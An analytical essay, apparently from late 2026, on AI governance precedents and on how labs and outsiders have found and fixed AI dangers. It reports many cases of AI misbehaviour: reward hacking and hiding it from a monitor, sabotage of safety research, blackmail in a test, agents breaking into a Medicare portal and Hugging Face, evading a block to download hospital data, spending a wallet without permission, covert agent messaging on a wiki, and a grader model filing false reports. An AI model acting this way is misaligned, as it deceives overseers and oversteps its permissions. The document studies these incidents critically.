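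American reactors had reached the later stage by 1972. The plants running, under construction or on order had a combined capacity equal to about 40% of the country's total generating capacity in 1970. Utilities stood to lose millions of dollars for every month of delay, and the Atomic Energy Commission licensed their reactors before it had finished settling the safety rules.

Builders favor the first half of the dilemma, and the history of recombinant DNA partly supports Dario Amodei's argument that early rules would have targeted the wrong risks, since the first precautions were stricter than most experiments needed. But the second half is a reason not to wait to set rules. A limit on training that would have been a nuisance to Anthropic in 2021 could now threaten leases worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

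Critics are right that limits are less disruptive when imposed early, but an early warning is a poor guide to which limits to choose. If governments had turned Berg's moratorium into a permanent ban, they would have prevented very little disease and might have lost the human insulin that scientists first made in *E. coli* in 1978.

Collingridge advised people to expect mistakes and to prefer decisions they can reverse. The moratorium was reversible because it lasted only until scientists had met and thought again. A lab can withdraw a model that it offers through its own servers, but not one whose parameters it has published. On the same principle, critics could ask for strict laws that expire unless legislators renew them, and builders could avoid contracts they can pay for only by growing.

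With AI, there may be very little time between when it is too early to act and when it is too late. Amodei thought 2023 was too early for a pause, but by September 2026 he feared a disaster within a year. If he was right both times, the time to act was a period of about three years, and Congress often takes longer than that to pass a law.

### Where AI differs

People on every side of the AI debate use these precedents. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute gathered AI researchers at Asilomar itself, where they agreed on 23 principles. Demis Hassabis and Ilya Sutskever signed them. One principle was that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. But the researchers did not name any experiments to defer, whereas Berg's letter had named two kinds.

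The institute was more specific in March 2023, when it published an open letter asking all labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited human cloning as a technology that society had paused. No major lab stopped, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched xAI that year. The people who wrote the 1974 appeal would have done the experiments themselves, and most of them depended on public grants. By 2023 the leading labs had customers and investors, and no funding agency could make them stop.

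Others look to nuclear weapons for a precedent. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Sutskever suggested in May 2023 that superintelligence might eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert uranium or plutonium to bombs. Compute resembles uranium in that frontier labs need a lot of it and large data centres are hard to hide. But anyone who steals a model can copy it as often as they like, which is impossible with uranium. Inspectors would also have to keep lowering their limits on compute as algorithms improved.

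Amodei compares the rules he wants to aircraft certification, which resembles reactor licensing. In both industries engineers can usually say what each part is for and why it failed. AI developers often can't explain why a model did something, and they replace the model within months. Outsiders also have less evidence than Ford and Kendall did, because most of the evidence about a frontier model belongs to the company that sells it. The American civilian reactor programme was not secret, and Oak Ridge employed experts who did not work for the reactor manufacturers.

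Cal Newport's comparison with self-driving cars works well for harms that happen often, such as bad medical advice, because a regulator could count them and see which safeguards reduced them. NHTSA learned how effective seat belts and air bags were by studying thousands of fatal crashes, and it could not assess a new device until enough cars on the road had it. Nobody can test a safeguard against losing control of AI this way, because even one failure might be too many.

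## Who has found and fixed the dangers of AI so far

By late 2026, enough evidence about frontier models was public to compare the labs that build them with outsiders. Outsiders usually foresaw dangers earlier, and labs have made nearly all the fixes. It is harder to judge who has done more to detect the dangers, because the labs decide how much outsiders can examine.

### Who named the risks

The broadest warnings came from people outside any AI company. In 1960 the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that people who give a machine a purpose and cannot interrupt it had better be sure it is the purpose they really want. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal would give a capable AI a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom described an AI that behaves well while it is weak and stops doing so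 once it is strong enough.

Outsiders have also named more practical dangers. In 2022 Simon Willison, an independent software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" for an attack in which a web page or email contains instructions for the AI that reads it.

Lab researchers have more often been the first to identify risks that come from how they build models. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers reported that models' ability to read very long prompts, which several companies were advertising, gave people a new way to bypass the models' safeguards. The researchers warned other developers before publishing.

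*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) is hard to credit to either AI's builders or their critics. Three of its authors worked at Google, including Dario Amodei, one worked at OpenAI, and two were at universities. They turned worries like Wiener's into problems that engineers could test. In one example, a cleaning robot earns a reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision. The authors called this *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

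Labs have raised false alarms too. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months, partly because it feared people would use the model to write fake news. It released the full version after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

### What the labs detected

By 2025 reward hacking was a practical problem. OpenAI's researchers reported that March that a model they were training to write code had learned to cheat on its tests. A second model, assigned to watch for cheating, caught 95% of cases when it could read the first model's written reasoning and 60% when it could see only the actions. When the researchers penalised the first model for writing about cheating, it often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. They could do this experiment because they had access to a model in training and its full reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to customers.

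In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that they had given a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on some of the company's real coding tasks. The model learned to cheat and also became worse behaved in general. When the researchers asked it to help with research on detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

Another of Anthropic's findings came from a test that a university with a modest budget could have run through AI companies' paid services. In June 2025 the company put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at a fictional firm, where each learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's own model, blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, so the figure doesn't show how often this would happen in a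 real office.

OpenAI made its most alarming discoveries by searching its own records. After the Hugging Face break-in, it reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It found that one of its agents had broken into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

### What outsiders detected

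In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues, mostly from universities and small research groups, used OpenAI's public service for customising its models to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The customised model then gave disturbing answers, such as that AIs should enslave people, to questions unrelated to code. It did this about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, while the original model never did.

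Government institutes have had more access. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had an early look at ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer, and later attacked the released version. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the centre had found two flaws that together could let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using. The attack worked about half the time.

Some volunteers have investigated AI agents using only the public internet. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, found that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a nearly abandoned German programming wiki. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's agents had used the site for about two months as a private message board, where they shared tips on cheating and on hiding their behaviour from people. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026)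 reports that other volunteers then found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. They could read the messages but usually could not tell which company ran the agents, and nobody has independently confirmed much of what they found.

The most detailed outside investigation needed OpenAI's help. METR (2026) and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI, examined the attack on Hugging Face. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Willison notes that METR's team spent six days on OpenAI's premises. The investigators took no payment. They thanked OpenAI for sharing more data, which they thought greatly strengthened the report, but they will need the company's permission for another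 such investigation.

### Who made the repairs

| Finding | Who made it | Access needed | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model hides its cheating when penalised for writing about it | OpenAI | A model in training and its full reasoning | OpenAI advised developers against strong penalties of this kind |
| Learning to cheat leads to sabotage | Anthropic | The company's training tasks | Anthropic changed how it trains Claude |
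| Models blackmail a fictional executive | Anthropic | Mostly public services | Anthropic released the test for others to use |
| An agent broke into the Medicare portal | OpenAI | Its own records | OpenAI tightened its tests, and the Australian agency secured its portal |
| Training on insecure code makes a model behave badly elsewhere | University and independent researchers | A public service | OpenAI's researchers found a way to reverse the effect |
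| An attacker could take over ChatGPT Agent's computer | A US government centre | An early look, then the public product | OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day |
| Agents used a wiki as a message board | Volunteers | Public web pages | OpenAI promised fuller disclosure |
| About 700 agents joined the Hugging Face attack | METR and Redwood Research | Six days at OpenAI, and its data | Nothing traceable to this investigation alone |

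Outsiders have sometimes worked out a remedy too. Anthropic found that it could prevent most of the wider bad behaviour by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that exercise. The model still learned to cheat, but apparently did not learn that it was a model that breaks rules. Outside researchers had published a similar method a month earlier, though they could not have applied it to Claude.

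Users prompted one of the fastest repairs. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model began to flatter people excessively. *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a forum post, blames the company's use of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in training, since people tend to reward praise. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt before the release that the model was slightly off, but the company went ahead because its other tests looked good and trial users liked the model. It withdrew the update only after users complained publicly, though it did so within days.

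OpenAI's repairs after the 2026 break-ins were broader. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the company cut its models off from the live internet during training and tests, strengthened security, and began monitoring all such runs for misbehaviour. These precautions are sensible, but they mostly contain a misbehaving model and do little to change its inclinations. Mowshowitz made this objection after an earlier incident, when OpenAI paused internal use of a model to build safeguards. He praised the pause and OpenAI's openness about it, but he thought a model's willingness to get around its instructions to finish a task was the most classic failure that AI safety researchers had predicted.

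### What each side chose to study

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared the research of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with that of six American universities. They identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. Universities contributed to 795 of these and companies to 383. When a paper's authors came from several institutions, the study divided the credit among those institutions.

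Companies devoted 16% of their research output to safety and reliability, compared with 12% for universities. Other researchers cited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on these subjects far more often than they cited any of the universities. The companies concentrated on making models follow instructions and on testing them before release, and left research on bias almost entirely to academics.

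Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risks in everyday use. Their counts work out as follows.

| Subject | University papers per 1,000 on generative AI | Company papers per 1,000 on generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| Hallucinations and coding errors | 8 | 16 |
| Persuasion, addiction, flattery and reward hacking | 4 | 4 |
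| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Companies were twice as likely as universities to study mistakes that annoy customers, and about a third as likely to study misinformation. This fits the paper's argument that commercial incentives shape what companies study. But universities, which had no product to protect, studied how models manipulate people or cheat just as rarely. Of some 5,100 papers from the two groups, only about 22 covered those subjects, and none covered addiction or people forming relationships with chatbots. Flattery later caused OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o, and reward hacking, a form of cheating, is a leading explanation for the Hugging Face attack.

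The study's keyword search misses papers that use other words, and its data omit the roughly 13,000 citations to OpenAI's most influential paper on training models to follow instructions. The study also leaves out research that companies keep private, and a published paper may not have made anyone safer.

Strauss and colleagues attributed the labs' focus on unreleased models partly to a philosophy that puts "speculative future dangers" ahead of present harms. That criticism is now weaker in one respect, because the break-ins of 2026 happened during training and testing. Their complaint about access still holds, because companies can see how people use AI and universities mostly can't. OpenAI, for example, has AI models search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user's mood got worse and check whether ChatGPT did something to cause it. A university would struggle to get enough conversations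 to try this.

### Incidents the public heard about late

By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Forlini reports that most of them happened in May or June, and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one case an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website that had at first blocked it. Its written reasoning contained repeated doubts about whether this was ethical, but it carried on. In another, a model paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet it had no permission to use. In the latest case, from 6 October, a model assigned to grade other models tried to submit false reports.

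Yoshua Bengio offered an explanation for this kind of behaviour in September. If a model cheats and the automatic grader doesn't detect it, the model is still rewarded and becomes more likely to cheat again. OpenAI's account of the hospital case partly supports him, because the grader marked some of the agent's answers correct and others incorrect, and did not consistently flag its conduct. OpenAI has since improved its grading.

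The Medicare case is the best documented, because Australia's government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. The agent got into the portal on 19 June while researching medical spending. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but the company did not tell Services Australia, the agency responsible, until 10 September, when it wrote to an address meant for tips from the public. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

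News of the breach took 92 days to reach the Australian prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to discover what its agent had done and at least 29 to decide whom to tell and how. The Australian government took nine days to pass the message on, including almost 36 hours before Services Australia noticed the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). That seems fair. OpenAI may have needed the first 54 days to search billions of records, but it is hard to see why it took another month to send an email.

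Outside pressure probably helped to make these cases public. When the wiki story broke, OpenAI said it had considered the incident similar to others it had already shared, which suggests that it knew about the wiki before the volunteers' report. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the statement, in which the company accepted that its disclosure practices "need to expand" and promised a framework. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported the first results on 16 September, along with a new internal process for reporting safety problems.

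The 19 cases don't show that OpenAI's agents are the worst behaved. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list compiled earlier in 2026, includes 21 incidents that Anthropic had described in reports on its own models, and only three that OpenAI had published. OpenAI's total rose later partly because it looked harder and published more. A lab that never searched its records would have no incidents to report. The list warns that it cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies had missed or kept to themselves.

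Two independent searches would give a better idea of how many incidents are missing. Suppose a lab publishes 20 incidents, and outsiders working separately find 10, of which five are on the lab's list. Since the lab published half of the incidents the outsiders found, it seems to have published about half of all those that could be found, so the total is about 40 (20 × 10 / 5). Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate would be too low if both sides tended to find the same obvious cases. Outsiders would also need access to the lab's records to search them separately.

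### Whether the labs kept their promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether 16 companies had kept the commitments they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find faults, and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, Apple scored lowest at 13%, and the average was 53%.

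The companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where the average score was 17% and 11 of them scored zero. But a zero meant only that the researchers had found no public evidence of protection. Some of the 11 hardly develop models at all. A company might also sensibly keep its security arrangements secret, so the scores may understate what companies had done.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies promised to publish safety frameworks setting out how they would handle severe risks. Eight of them had not published one by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

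Companies that did publish frameworks have sometimes weakened them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that xAI and Google DeepMind had made some commitments vaguer or weaker without clear justification, while Anthropic had explained why it dropped its pledge to pause. But *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes that labs did not announce, points out that Anthropic also removed a commitment to delete a model's parameters in certain circumstances. Anthropic announced the removal of such commitments in general but did not mention that one.

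The newest broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4.3, a C+, according to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, both a C according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI, the Chinese lab DeepSeek and the French lab Mistral failed. No company scored above a C- for its plans to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe. The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous.

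The institute is not neutral, since it organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and its panel included prominent critics of the labs. The grades also cover policies and openness, not just the models. Still, the critics ranked the companies in roughly the order you would expect from their published work, and gave credit to labs they dislike. OpenAI scored 83% with Wang and colleagues but got a C from the panel because the researchers assessed whether companies had done what they promised, while the panel assessed whether what they had done was enough.

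### Who has been willing to stop

Axios reported on 24 November 2026, five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the labs. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. Some hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it.

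The staff disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problem could be fixed. Others wanted to keep future frontier models for use inside the companies, or to stop training new ones. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so had drawbacks. It said it had already delayed the early training of one recent model to improve security.

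Two dozen anonymous sources may not be representative, because worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones. "Many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. But people who own shares in these companies have little to gain from such a story, and the published incidents make it believable. The incidents also support Anthropic's reply, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were running inside OpenAI. Outsiders would also be even less likely to see the danger if a lab kept its strongest models to itself.

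The labs have sometimes briefly paused training. Gioino reports that in September OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months after another agent escaped from its test environment. Sam Altman told the journalist Alex Heath, whom Mowshowitz quotes, that OpenAI had paused training its Astra model for two weeks and was holding back a larger training run until new safeguards were ready. "I think it is a good time to slow down," he said. By mid-October Astra was OpenAI's flagship product. OpenAI must have given something up by pausing, and outsiders could not have forced it to. But OpenAI chose when each pause would end, and it disclosed no independent body that had to agree.

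Outsiders with legal powers have stopped AI products. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about a month, until OpenAI changed its privacy practices. The regulator could act because the service was public and the problem was visible from outside. No government has publicly ordered a lab to stop training a frontier model, and Australia's experience suggests that officials might learn of a reason to do so only months later, in an email from the lab.
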